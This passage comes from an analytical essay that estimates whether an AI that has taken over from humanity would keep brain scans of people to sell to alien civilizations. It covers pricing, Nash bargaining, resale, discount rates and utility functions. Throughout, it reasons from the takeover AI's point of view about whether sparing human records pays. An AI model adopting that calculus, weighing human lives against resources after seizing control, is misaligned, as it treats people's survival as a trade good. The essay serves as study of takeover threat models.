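A penalty also matters only if a neighbour would impose it. According to *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, attacking a civilization that commands the energy of a whole galaxy would take far more mass and energy than defending it, and the war could last millions or even billions of years. The attacker would probably use up more than it could hope to gain. Notes from a Foresight Institute talk, *Game Theory of Cooperating w. Extraterrestrial Intelligence & Future Civilizations*, also list a defender's advantage, nearly equal technology and scorched-earth strategies among the things that would stop wars in space. Records suit a scorched-earth strategy because the AI could erase them before an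 attacker reached them.

If defence is that strong, few civilizations would go to war over a species that is already dead. They might more believably threaten not to cooperate with the AI, but then it would lose only the value of their cooperation.

### The highest and lowest acceptable price

A buyer's highest acceptable price is what the records are worth to it, minus what it would get from the best substitute. Imagine a scientific buyer that values the records at a billionth of its resources. It could learn 99 percent as much by simulating evolved minds of its own, using a trillionth of its resources. Its highest price is then

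10⁻⁹ − (0.99 × 10⁻⁹ − 10⁻¹²) = 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹

The substitute cuts the price by almost 99 percent. But a rescuer or collector who wants the actual people of Earth has no good substitute, and might pay close to the full value.

These are fractions of the buyer's resources, while V is a fraction of the AI's. If the buyer holds ten times as many galaxies as the AI, its offer is ten times as large when expressed as a fraction of the AI's resources.

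A buyer's offer also depends on how its interest grows with its wealth. A rescuer might set aside a fixed share of its resources for lost species, which is what Greenblatt means by slight caring, and so offer more stars the more it owns. A research project that needs the output of one star still needs only that much after its sponsor takes another galaxy. For a civilization with 10¹⁷ stars, that project is worth only 10⁻¹⁷ of its resources.

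The AI's lowest acceptable price is almost zero. By the time a buyer appears, the AI has already spent resources on scanning and storage, and it can't recover them by refusing to sell. Handing over a copy takes a trivial amount of energy. C therefore determines whether the AI makes the records, but has no effect on the price it would accept later. The AI should refuse a low offer only if selling would spoil a better deal with the same buyer or somebody else.

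### How much is left to learn from humans

Scientific buyers may be the easiest to find, but they also have the most substitutes for records of humans. Commenters in Sotala's LessWrong thread argued about this long before anyone discussed selling brain scans. One side held that humans reveal so much about what aliens might be like that an AI could study them for billions of years. A critic answered that as an AI put more resources into modelling aliens, it would get fewer insights from each unit and could act on fewer of those insights. Another added that even an inexhaustible subject is worth studying only if that is a better use of resources than everything else the AI could do.

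The reply was that history is valuable and irreplaceable. That is a good reason to keep records while their value is unknown, especially if they take up little room. It is much weaker evidence that a buyer would pay a lot, since many irreplaceable things are worth very little.

The same side also conceded that human history would matter less once an AI had met advanced aliens. This is a serious problem for a seller, because a sale can happen only after contact. By then the buyer can study at least one live alien civilization, the AI itself.

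A standard statistical rule gives a rough idea of how fast the returns might fall. If a civilization estimates what aliens are like from n independent examples, its typical error is proportional to 1/√n, so a second example reduces the error by 29 percent and the 10,001st by 0.005 percent. A buyer whose territory had already produced 10,000 species like ours would gain very little from one more. The decline would be slower if most of those species had left only ruins, or if few of them had built an AI that took over, because human records would then be a rarer kind of evidence.

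### Splitting the gain

When the most the buyer would pay is well above the least the seller would accept, both gain from any price in between, and they have to bargain over it. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, derived a rule for which deal they should reach. He assumed that both sides are rational, equally good at bargaining and fully aware of what the other wants. He also assumed that they wouldn't settle for a deal if another was better for both, and that ruling out deals they wouldn't have chosen anyway wouldn't change the result. Under these assumptions, they choose the deal that maximizes one side's gain multiplied by the other's.

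Suppose the buyer would pay up to 200,000 stars and the AI would accept anything above zero.

| Price in stars | AI's gain | Buyer's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 50,000 | 150,000 | 7.5 billion |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 10 billion |
| 150,000 | 150,000 | 50,000 | 7.5 billion |

The paper's estimate is 100,000 stars, halfway between the two limits. The scientific buyer in the earlier example would pay 5.5 × 10⁻¹² of its resources.

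Nash gets an equal split like this when both sides have a common medium of exchange, such as money. Stars could serve as that medium if each side values every extra star as much as the last. The records then add the same amount to the AI's payoff even if the buyer pays in knowledge. If the buyer's knowledge is worth K to the AI, and the buyer would pay up to W for the records, the two sides have K to share without the records and K + W with them. The AI gets half in either case, so the records are worth W/2 to it.

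An AI that bargained badly, or was in more of a hurry than the buyer, would get less than half of the gain. But its exact share matters little, because nine tenths of the gain is only nine times as much as one tenth, and nobody knows the buyer's highest price to within a factor of a million. Nash's assumption that each side fully knows the other's preferences is a bigger problem, because a rescuer has every reason to hide how much it cares, and an AI that guessed too high could lose the sale.

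### Selling something that buyers can copy

Because the records are data, the AI can sell a copy and keep the original, which raises V. On the undecided view of alien demand, an AI with eleven neighbours has an average of about 2.7 willing buyers when it has any. If each paid the same amount, V would be about 2.7 times the price of one copy.

Buyers could copy the records too. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, observed that without legal protection, any one purchaser of information can destroy the seller's monopoly by reproducing the information at little or no cost. Copyright would be hard to enforce between galaxies, so the AI could lose its monopoly after the first sale.

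Ali, Chen-Zion and Lillethun (2022), in *Reselling Information*, worked out how much a seller loses this way. In their example, one seller faces two buyers who each value the information at 1, and every pair splits its gains equally. If buyers can't resell, each pays one half and the seller collects 1 in total. If they can resell, then after the first sale two parties have the information and compete to supply the remaining buyer. The formula for the price that this buyer pays simplifies to

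1 / (2 + x)

where x is the rate at which each pair gets chances to trade, divided by the rate at which they discount the future. When x is 1, the last buyer pays a third. When x is 100, it pays about 1 percent. Patient civilizations have a large x, so the price for the last buyer falls almost to zero.

The seller does even worse if it is willing to sell to whichever buyer it meets next. Each buyer then prefers to wait for the other to buy first, so the first price also falls towards zero. The seller can avoid this by choosing one buyer and refusing to deal with the other until that sale is done. The chosen buyer can't gain by waiting, so it pays one half.

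Ali and colleagues also found a way for the seller to earn as much as it would if resale were impossible. It charges one buyer one half for the right to buy second, when the information will be nearly free, then sells the information to the other buyer for one half, for a total of 1. With more buyers, it collects advance payments from all but one before releasing anything. The AI would find this difficult, because it may meet its neighbours hundreds of millions of years apart and would have to delay the first sale until nearly all of them had paid.

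The AI's neighbours are also well placed to undercut it by reselling the records to each other. When expanding civilizations fill space, three territories generally meet along each edge and four at each corner. Euler's formula for polyhedra then implies that the borders of a territory with F neighbours have an average of 6 − 12/F edges, or about five when F is eleven. At each edge of the border between the AI and a buyer, a third civilization touches both. A typical buyer could therefore resell to about five of the AI's other neighbours. If the buyer also has eleven neighbours, it touches about five civilizations that the AI never meets. The chance to resell to those civilizations makes the records worth more to the buyer, which raises the price the AI can ask.

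A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* expected stored humans to sell for more if curious zookeepers bid against altruists. But bidders don't have to outbid each other if the AI can sell everyone a copy, so it would have to promise to sell only once. *Selling Information in Competitive Environments* (Bonatti, Dahleh et al., 2023) found that selling to just one buyer becomes more profitable when buyers compete with each other. A collector might pay extra to own the only humans in the region, and a rescuer might pay extra to keep them away from a torturer.

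Rescuers can also lower the price without meaning to. If they care only that the recorded people live again somewhere, each of them benefits when another one pays, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to pay.

Arrow identified another difficulty, now known as Arrow's paradox. A buyer can't know what a piece of information is worth until it has seen it, and after that it no longer needs to pay. The problem remains even if buyers can confirm that the records are genuine, because a genuine archive of eight billion people might teach an alien scientist nothing new. Arrow thought a buyer might base its offer on the average value of similar information in the past. A scientist who had learned little from most species' records would then offer little for ours, however unusual they were.

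The AI could show the scientist a sample, but a sample of a few thousand people might be all the scientist needed. It could instead release the archive gradually and collect payment as it went, a solution that Ali and colleagues credit to Hörner and Skrzypacz. Arrow's paradox hardly affects what rescuers would pay, because they want the people, whatever the records turn out to contain.

If the AI can control resale, it might collect nearly three times the price of one copy, and a little more for exclusive rights; otherwise it collects the price of one copy at most. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty about what any single buyer would pay.

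### Time in transit

A seller whose customer is far away has to wait for payment. In Krugman (2010), in *The Theory of Interstellar Trade*, the economist Paul Krugman asked how merchants should charge interest on goods that travel at close to the speed of light, when less time passes on the ship than at home. He wrote the article as a joke in 1978, but the economics is sound. A merchant who doesn't send a cargo can buy a bond at home instead, and the bond grows by the clocks at home. Those are therefore the clocks to use. If the journey takes N years each way and the interest rate is r, a round trip pays only if the merchant's revenue is at least

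(cost of the goods + cost of the ship) × (1 + r)²ᴺ

At a rate of one part in a million per year and a journey of 5 million years each way, the cargo has to bring in about 22,000 times what the merchant spent. A merchant who measured the journey time by the clock on a ship travelling at 99 percent of the speed of light would calculate a factor of only four, and would send out many cargoes that made heavy losses.

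Interest matters less for human records than for ordinary goods. It applies to what the seller gives up at the start, and a copy of the records takes almost no resources to make and can be sent as a signal. Waiting for payment still matters, because if the AI could have invested the payment at the same rate, a payment that arrives after 10 million years is worth 1/22,000 as much as the same payment now. But the AI can avoid most of the wait by keeping a copy near each border and accepting payment in stars that are already there.

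Nobody knows what interest rate to use. Krugman shows that competition will equalize rates on two planets whose inhabitants can hold assets on both, provided the planets aren't moving relative to each other. That condition roughly holds for neighbouring galaxies, but not for galaxies far apart in an expanding universe. Rates may be close to zero by then anyway, because interest reflects how fast invested resources can grow, and civilizations that have filled all the space they can reach have little room left for growth.

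### A range for the price

A small share of a large endowment can still be a large amount. An AI with 10⁶ galaxies of 10¹¹ stars each has 10¹⁷ stars, so a price of 10⁻¹² of its endowment is 100,000 stars. Christiano compares such a share with humanity's resources in *But why would the AI kill us?*, and the last column of the table extends the comparison to other shares.

| Price as a fraction of the endowment | Stars | The same share of humanity's resources |
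|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁸ | a tenth of a star | a hundredth of a cent a year |
| 10⁻¹² | 100,000 | $100 a year |
| 10⁻⁹ | 100 million | $100,000 a year |
| 10⁻⁶ | 100 billion, or one galaxy | $100 million a year |

For a buyer as rich as the AI, paying a whole galaxy for the people of one planet would take the same share of its wealth as $100 million a year takes of ours, which wouldn't be an extraordinary budget for a large museum or a rescue programme. Prices in the bottom two rows are therefore believable for a civilization that sets aside a fixed share of its wealth for such things. A scientist with good substitutes, or a buyer that needs only enough for one small project, belongs near the top of the table.

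In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt estimates a 75 percent chance that trade would justify spending more than one ten-billionth of an AI's resources on keeping humans alive. If the chance of contact is one half and the chance of finding a buyer is one third, sales to neighbours could justify that spending only if V were above 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is a fairly high price. His estimate also counts bargains with beings the AI never meets, so he needn't believe that neighbours alone would pay so much.

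A range from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁶ covers most of these cases, with 10⁻¹² in the middle. The inequality uses the average, however, which is about 4 × 10⁻⁸ if every order of magnitude in the range is equally likely. That is 40,000 times the middle value, because a few very generous buyers outweigh all the rest. Raising the top of the range to ten galaxies would raise the average about ninefold. The estimate of V therefore depends mostly on how generous the most generous buyers are, and no evidence settles how generous that is.

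## Working out the expected payoff

An AI has resource-linear utility if every extra unit of resources is worth as much to it as the last. For such an AI, the expected payoff is P × S × V, which is then compared with the cost, C. In the table, the generous case uses the top of each range from the earlier sections, the sceptical case uses the bottom, and the middle case uses the central values. The last two columns divide the payoff by the cost, so the AI should keep the records wherever the ratio is above 1.

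| Case | P | S | V | Expected payoff | Payoff ÷ cost if C = 10⁻¹² | Payoff ÷ cost if C = 10⁻²⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 0.9 | 0.8 | 10⁻⁶ | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 720,000 | 7 × 10¹³ |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.33 | 10⁻¹² | 1.7 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.17 | 17 million |
| Sceptical | 0.05 | 0.05 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁻²¹ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.25 |

The generous case passes at both costs. The middle case passes only at the lower cost, because at the higher cost V equals C and the sale is uncertain, so its expected value is less than C. The sceptical case fails at both costs, though only by a factor of four at the lower one.

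The two outer cases are more extreme than they look, because each takes all three inputs from the same end of their ranges. Someone who doubts that aliens exist, for example, has no particular reason to think that any aliens who do exist are stingy.

### Break-even prices and what moves the answer

The break-even price, C divided by P × S, lets a reader judge the result without guessing V. The table includes the cost of a one-minute delay, which the AI might need to preserve people's brains.

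| Case | P × S | Nearly two days' delay (C = 10⁻¹²) | One minute's delay (C = 4 × 10⁻¹⁶) | No delay (C = 10⁻²⁰) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 0.72 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹² | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Middle | 0.17 | 6 × 10⁻¹² | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 6 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Sceptical | 0.0025 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

In the middle case, an AI with a million galaxies needs to sell the records for 600,000 stars if they delay it by nearly two days, and for less than a hundredth of a star if they don't delay it at all. On Christiano's scale, where a trillionth of humanity's resources is $100 a year, 600,000 stars corresponds to $600 a year.

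The price, V, affects the payoff far more than the two probabilities, P and S. Across their ranges, V changes the payoff a trillionfold, while P changes it 18-fold and S changes it 16-fold. The cost, C, varies by a factor of 100 million. Together, P and S can change the payoff by a factor of about 290, so they determine whether keeping the records is worthwhile only when V is between about 1.4 and 400 times C. At the higher cost, that interval covers about a fifth of V's range on a logarithmic scale. Outside it, the answer is the same whichever rule for reasoning about observers the AI follows.

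C depends mostly on whether the AI has to slow down. In a comment on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt says that the main drawback of uploading people is the small delay from rounding them up and scanning them before they die, which is comparable to the delay from moving them into shelters. Preserving brains first and scanning them later avoids most of this delay, but the AI still has to round people up.

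### Why the middle price is the wrong one to multiply

The middle case mistakenly uses the middle of the price range. The inequality requires the average, which is close to the top when a range covers many orders of magnitude.

Suppose there are only three possible prices, 10⁻¹⁴, 10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹⁰, all equally likely. If P × S is one sixth, the middle price gives a payoff of 1.7 × 10⁻¹³, which is a sixth of the higher cost. But the average price is

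(10⁻¹⁴ + 10⁻¹² + 10⁻¹⁰) / 3 ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹¹

and the payoff is therefore 5.6 × 10⁻¹², more than five times the cost. The AI should keep the records even though two of the three prices would be too low to justify it. Almost all of the average comes from the highest price, and doubling the lowest would hardly change it.

Using the average of the full price range, about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸, raises the middle payoff to 6 × 10⁻⁹, which is 6,000 times the higher cost. Prices between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ make up a twelfth of the range but contribute 90 percent of the average. If nobody would pay more than 10⁻¹⁰ of the AI's endowment, the middle payoff would fall to just below the higher cost.

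The weakest part of the result is therefore probably its assumption about the most generous buyers. Wei Dai, who writes on decision theory, gave a reason to doubt their generosity when discussing a different scheme. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) proposes that humans who survive in other versions of history could reward AIs for sparing people. Dai objected that money matters less to us as we get richer, partly because we spend it on means to other ends and use up the best opportunities. A mature civilization spending on its ultimate goals may never run out of good uses for resources. Giving up a hundred-millionth of its resources would then be a bigger sacrifice for it than for us, and comparisons with human budgets would make high prices seem more plausible than they are.

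Matolcsi had a similar worry about himself. He wanted to commit to the scheme in advance because, after a million safe years, he might no longer think saving people in other worlds was worth ten planets. These are good reasons to think most rescuers would pay little. But even if only one in a thousand paid 10⁻⁶ and the rest paid nothing, the average price would be 10⁻⁹, well above the middle of the range.

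An AI that could work out the price in advance wouldn't need the average. With P × S at one sixth, it would keep the records at the higher cost only if the price was above 6 × 10⁻¹², as it is in 44 percent of the range. At the lower cost, it would keep them at any price in the range. But it probably couldn't work out the price that early. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* pointed out that the AI has to decide before it has built its largest computers, when it doesn't know which aliens are out there or what they would bid.

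### Inputs that move together

Multiplying separate averages for S and V can give the wrong answer if the two are linked. For example, suppose there are two equally likely kinds of universe. In one, concern for strangers is common, S is 0.6 and the price V is 10⁻⁹. In the other, S is 0.06 and V is 10⁻¹². Multiplying the average S by the average V gives 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the correct answer, the average of S × V across the two, is 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. If we swap the prices, so that buyers are common only where they pay little, the correct answer drops to 3 × 10⁻¹¹.

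The link between contact and the size of the endowment has a much larger effect. The AI might end up with a million galaxies if it has neighbours, but it could reach about 20 billion, or 20,000 times as many, if it is alone. A sale needs a neighbour, so V is a fraction of the smaller endowment. But the AI gives up resources for the records whether or not it has neighbours, and if it has none, a delay loses a fraction of the larger endowment. A delay of nearly two days loses about 2 billion stars in an empty universe, while a price of 10⁻¹² of the endowment brings in 100,000 stars in a crowded one.

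A resource-linear AI cares about the number of stars, so it can't simply compare the fractions. If k is how many times larger its endowment would be without neighbours, the records pay when

P × S × V > P × C + (1 − P) × k × C

When P is one half and k is 20,000, the right-hand side is about 10,000 times C. Possible losses in an empty universe dominate the decision, even though the AI could never sell anything there. The table shows the corrected ratio of payoff to cost.

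| Case | Nearly two days' delay | One minute's delay | No delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 360 | 900,000 | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
| Middle, with the average price | 0.6 | 1,500 | 60 million |
| Middle, with the middle price | 0.00002 | 0.04 | 1,700 |
| Sceptical | 10⁻¹³ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.00001 |

(If the AI spends C on materials instead of losing it to delay, it spends the same amount in either universe. That would lower the figures in the last column by a factor of ten at most.)

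The second row is the best single estimate. It implies that a resource-linear AI should accept a delay of about a day to make the records, but not much more. The longest acceptable delay depends on how much territory neighbours would leave the AI, and runs from about three hours to about a month over the range of sizes that Hanson and colleagues predict for expanding civilizations. If the AI can make the records with no delay, then with the middle values of P and S, keeping them is worthwhile at any average price above about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ of the endowment, or 60 stars. A price near the bottom of the range would be too low even with the generous values of P and S.

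P also matters more after the correction, because a higher P now lowers the expected cost as well as raising the chance of a sale. Increasing P from 0.05 to 0.9 multiplies the ratio of payoff to cost by about 170, compared with 18 before the correction.

### Losses from having the records

So far the estimate counts only what the AI could gain from having the records once it meets aliens. They could also hurt it. A rival that got hold of them might learn how the AI's makers trained it, and use that to predict or exploit its behaviour. If H is the expected harm given contact, the P × S × V in the inequality becomes

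P × (S × V − H)

H should include only harms that the AI can't avoid by refusing to sell, such as harm from someone stealing the records. If a buyer would learn something damaging from the records, the AI can raise the price to compensate or turn the buyer away.

Even a very unlikely theft could cancel most of the gain. In the middle case with the average price, S × V is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that a rival steals the records and uses them to take 1 percent of the AI's territory, H is 10⁻⁸. Because the average price depends on rare, very generous buyers, the estimate has to include rare disasters too. The AI can reduce the risk by erasing archives near a border that looks dangerous, if it notices the danger in time.

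A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* compared keeping humans for trade to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because the possible reward is so large. The usual reply is that there might be several gods who want different things. Likewise, some aliens might pay extra for a living humanity with its own star system, while others might prefer a pristine stored copy to people who had spent millions of years in poor conditions.

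This objection is weaker for records than for living people. The AI can run the stored people later if a customer wants them alive, or delete them if a customer will pay to have them gone. An AI that never made the records can't offer either. The objection succeeds only if some aliens would punish the AI merely for making the records, about as often and as heavily as others would pay for them.

### How published judgments compare

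Greenblatt estimates a 75 percent chance that trade would justify using a ten-billionth of an AI's resources to keep humans alive, provided that AIs care about bargains with beings they never meet and nobody offers more for a different outcome. If each condition independently had an 80 percent chance of holding, the overall chance would be 48 percent.

His figure includes those bargains as well as sales to neighbours. Sales alone could justify that much spending only if the price were above 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, and only 27 percent of the price range is that high. Correcting for the size of the endowment would make the spending even harder to justify. His greater confidence must come from the other bargains or from a more hopeful view of aliens.

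Some of it does come from his view of aliens. In the discussion under Matolcsi, Greenblatt guessed that evolved life controls about half of all resources and would often pay a moderate amount to rescue other species. Even if its share was only a thousandth, he expected that it could prevent the worst killing. He had bargains at a distance in mind too, but we can apply his guesses to neighbours. Suppose the AI has a one in two chance of meeting eleven neighbours as rich as itself, and evolved life controls half of their resources. For the AI to expect payments worth a ten-billionth of its endowment, evolved life would need to spend only about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ of its resources on humans. If evolved life controls a thousandth, it would need to spend about 2 × 10⁻⁸, which is like humanity spending nearly $2 million a year. Neither amount looks absurd. But the calculation assumes that all of the evolved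 life nearby wants to pay for humans, which is the most doubtful part.

Soares doubts that a sale to aliens is more likely than not. The middle case supports this doubt, with a 17 percent chance of meeting a willing buyer, but the generous case does not, with a 72 percent chance.

The commenter who raised Pascal's wager gave the lowest figure, a chance below 1 percent (before allowing for error) that trade saves us from something like death. The commenter also thought that even 10 percent was too high for the chance that trade leads to humanity straightforwardly surviving. Both estimates are about what happens to people, so an archive that nobody ever runs wouldn't count. The commenter agreed that an AI has some reason to preserve humanity just in case, a description Greenblatt didn't accept because he thinks it likely that somebody would pay.

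An AI might also fail to act on a small incentive. Greenblatt puts the chance of this at around 20 percent. The AI might be in too much of a hurry, be racing other AIs, or never get round to it. He notes that human organizations are almost always bad at pursuing tiny priorities that have little to do with the rest of their work, although he thinks an AI running a huge industrial expansion might do better.

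All of these numbers are rough. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort, and one reader complained of never knowing how seriously to take percentages like his. The range for V is also rough because it is based on analogies with human spending, not on observations of aliens.

### The payoff and the chance of a sale

Much of the disagreement between Greenblatt and his critics is about the difference between a good bet and a likely outcome. In discussing AIs that care slightly for humans, the commenter who raised Pascal's wager argued that sparing us may have a high expected value if it takes very few resources, but that this doesn't make it more likely than not that an AI cares in the right way.

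In the middle case, the AI has a one in six chance of ever finding a buyer. Only about 12 percent of the price range is above the average price, so the chance of a sale at more than that price is about 2 percent. The AI keeps the records for the sake of that 2 percent. If it can make them with no delay, the average price would justify keeping them even if the chance of a sale was about one in 200 million. With a minute's delay, the chance would have to be at least about one in 4,500.

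A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* wrote that paused uploads are effectively dead, because the chance of meeting an alien AI that cares about humans is tiny. Greenblatt agreed that an upload nobody ever restarts counts as a death, but he thought running a few would take so few resources that an AI with any motive to run them would. An AI that keeps uploads only to sell them has no such motive until a buyer asks for them to be running.

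## How the AI's utility function changes the answer

The calculation so far assumes a resource-linear AI, but an AI might instead care less about each extra star the more it already has. Economists describe such preferences with a utility function, U(R), which measures how well off an agent is with resources R. The agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility, the probability-weighted average of U over the possible outcomes. The slope of U, written U′(R), is the marginal utility, which is the value of one more small unit of resources to an agent that already has R.

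If the AI's utility is linear in resources, each extra unit adds the same amount of utility. If it is concave, each extra unit adds less than the one before, and if it is bounded, extra units eventually add almost nothing. An AI near its bound can still have a reason to sell the records, because each unit of resources it would spend on them is worth as little to it as each unit of the payment.

### Why a ceiling alone changes little

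Suppose the AI has R stars, the records use up c of them, and a sale would bring in v. Over a small enough change x, any smooth curve is nearly a straight line:

U(R + x) ≈ U(R) + x × U′(R)

If no buyer appears, x is −c. If one does, which has probability P × S, x is v − c. The average change in utility from keeping the records is therefore about

(P × S × v − c) × U′(R)

U′(R) is positive as long as the AI wants more resources, so the sign depends only on the part in brackets, which is the same comparison a resource-linear AI makes. A ceiling on utility makes U′(R) small, which shrinks the utility gained from selling the records and the utility lost by keeping them by the same factor.

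The linear approximation is very good at the prices considered here. If utility is the logarithm of resources, a payment of a millionth of the endowment adds ln(1.000001) to utility, and the approximation overstates this by only one part in two million. *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* cites a general proof by Arrow from 1971 that an agent with a smooth utility function will always accept a small enough stake in any bet that favours it on average. The paper adds that such agents are nearly risk-neutral even when the stakes are quite large.

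The size of this effect depends on how sharply the utility function bends. *Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, 2026), published by the research group Forethought, uses the bounded function 1 − e^(−αw), where w is wealth in dollars. If α is one millionth, the AI is roughly indifferent between $1,000 for certain and an even chance of $2,001, so it is nearly risk-neutral at that scale. But it would prefer a 51 percent chance of $4 million to a 50 percent chance of the entire universe.

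In stars, the same function is

U = 1 − e^(−R/b)

where b sets the scale on which the AI becomes satisfied. The central result fails when the cost is larger than b. If b is 10,000 stars and the records use up 100,000, losing those stars lowers the AI's utility about 22,000 times as much as any payment could raise it. Such an AI would refuse unless it was almost certain of a sale. It would still keep records that used a hundredth of a star.

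### When a payment is worth more

The derivation also assumed that the AI has the same R in every outcome, but the AI can make a sale only if it has neighbours, and neighbours take territory it would otherwise have had. It is therefore paid when it is poorer and values each star more.

Suppose contact has a probability of one half and leaves the AI with half the resources it would have alone. With logarithmic utility, the marginal utility of resources R is 1/R, so a star is worth twice as much after contact. The payoff comes only after contact, so it gets a weight of 2. If the records use up the same number of stars with or without contact, those stars get the average weight, (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5. Relative to the stars used, the payoff therefore counts 2/1.5, or about 1.33, times as much as in the linear calculation.

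In general, if a star is worth m times as much with neighbours as without, the payoff counts

m / (P × m + 1 − P)

times as much relative to the cost. For the bounded function, m is e raised to the power of the resources lost to neighbours divided by b.

| Utility function | Value of a star with neighbours, compared with none (m) | Boost to payoff relative to cost |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 1 |
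| Logarithmic | 2 | 1.33 |
| Bounded, b equal to the full endowment | 1.65 | 1.24 |
| Bounded, b a tenth of the full endowment | 148 | 1.99 |
| Bounded, b a hundredth of the full endowment | 5 × 10²¹ | 2 |

However much the value of a star rises, the boost never exceeds 1/P, where P is the probability of contact, because the AI also spends resources on the records in the outcome where stars are valuable. If P were 0.05, the limit would be 20.

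Records therefore work as insurance, since they pay out when the AI has less. This matters even for an AI whose choices don't normally depend on its wealth. Thornley and MacAskill point out that an agent with their utility function makes the same choices whatever independent risks it already faces. But the risk of having neighbours isn't independent of the sale, so it does affect the choice.

The utility function matters much more if neighbours leave the AI with a million galaxies instead of 20 billion and the main cost is delay. For an AI whose utility is linear in resources, most of the expected loss then comes from the possibility that the universe is empty. With logarithmic utility, losing a given fraction of the endowment to delay lowers utility equally at any size, so the rule needs no correction for the larger endowment and is again P × S × V > C. In the middle case with the average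 price, the payoff was 0.6 times the higher cost for a linear AI, but it is 6,000 times for a logarithmic one.

The bounded function can have an even larger effect. If b is 100,000 galaxies, a star is worth so much more with neighbours than without that m has nearly 87,000 digits. Losses in an empty universe then hardly matter, so P cancels from both sides, leaving S × V > C. Such an AI should decide as if contact were certain, and doesn't need to settle how to reason about observers.

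The table gives the longest delay worth accepting in the middle case with the average price, if the fronts meet after a billion years.

| Utility function | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|
| Convex (U = R²) | 5 seconds |
| Linear | about a day |
| Logarithmic | about 7 years |
| Bounded, b = 100,000 galaxies | about 8 years |

The convex AI values each extra star more than the last, so it cares even more than the linear one about the huge endowment it might have if it is alone. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) call moral views of this kind "ultra-fanatical", because someone who held them would accept a high risk of extinction to settle space slightly faster. They consider such views very implausible as ethics, but a misaligned AI might still have goals like these.

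They also show that a ceiling on utility can have no practical effect. Suppose an AI wants many paperclips in the whole universe, and its utility levels off at some total. If the universe is vast and already contains many paperclips made by others, everything the AI does changes the total only slightly. The utility curve is nearly straight over that small range, so the AI acts as if its utility were linear. The ceiling matters only if it applies to what the AI itself adds and is low enough for the AI to approach. So knowing that an AI has bounded utility isn't enough to choose a row of the table.

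### Impatience

An AI might also value resources less the later they arrive. If it discounts the future at a rate of r a year, a payment after T years is worth about e^(−rT) times as much as the same payment now.

| Discount rate per year | Value left after 200 million years | After 1 billion years | After 2 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 98 percent | 90 percent | 82 percent |
| 10⁻⁹ | 82 percent | 37 percent | 14 percent |
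| 10⁻⁸ | 14 percent | 0.005 percent | 0.0000002 percent |
| 1 percent | effectively nothing | effectively nothing | effectively nothing |

These waits cover the range that the grabby aliens model gives for the first meeting, but an impatient AI must also consider the small chance of a much earlier one. In the slower version of the model, the chance of having met a neighbour at first grows roughly in proportion to time. Averaged over the possible meeting dates, a sale discounted at 10⁻⁸ a year keeps about 5 percent of its value, a thousand times more than it would after a billion-year wait. At 10⁻⁹ a year, it keeps about 37 percent. At 1 percent a year, the buyer would have to arrive within a few centuries for the sale to keep more than a small fraction of its value.

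Impatience also increases the loss from delay, because a delay postpones everything the AI wants. At a discount rate of 10⁻⁸ a year, a day's delay loses the AI about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ of the value of its future, more than fifty times the share it would lose to cosmic expansion. An impatient AI therefore has less reason to stop and make the records, which are also worth less to it.

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt also thinks a slight concern for humans might not save them if the AI were so impatient that it saw a month's delay as losing much more than one part in a million of the value it could get. That threshold corresponds to a discount rate of about 10⁻⁵ a year. An AI at the threshold might still spare people because it cared about them, but it would give essentially no weight to a sale in a billion years. To value that sale at a third of its undiscounted price, the AI would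 need a discount rate about 12,000 times lower.

Nobody knows what discount rate a misaligned AI would have. Thornley and MacAskill use 10 percent a year to calculate the wage that would keep an AI cooperative. They chose that figure for illustration, but it is an ordinary rate for a business. An AI that applied it to decisions on cosmic timescales would delete the scans.

### Rare and enormous prices

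A patient, resource-linear AI has the opposite problem, because its estimate depends on the most generous buyers and its preferences don't cap the value of a payment at a millionth of its endowment. A one-in-28-million chance that a willing buyer would give up territory as large as the AI's own would by itself double the average price.

Philosophers use "fanaticism" or "recklessness" to mean a willingness to give up any certain benefit for a tiny chance of a large enough one. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) introduces the idea with a story about a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by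 only 0.1 percent. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is worth 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

Suppose an agent is offered a series of trades, each of which makes the possible prize enormously larger but adds a tiny risk. The agent has three options, all uncomfortable. It can be reckless and take every trade, be timid and refuse at least one, or deny that a series of improvements leaves it better off. An agent that maximizes expected utility is reckless if its utility has no upper limit and timid if it has one. An AI with linear utility would therefore take every trade, while an AI with bounded utility would stop at some point.

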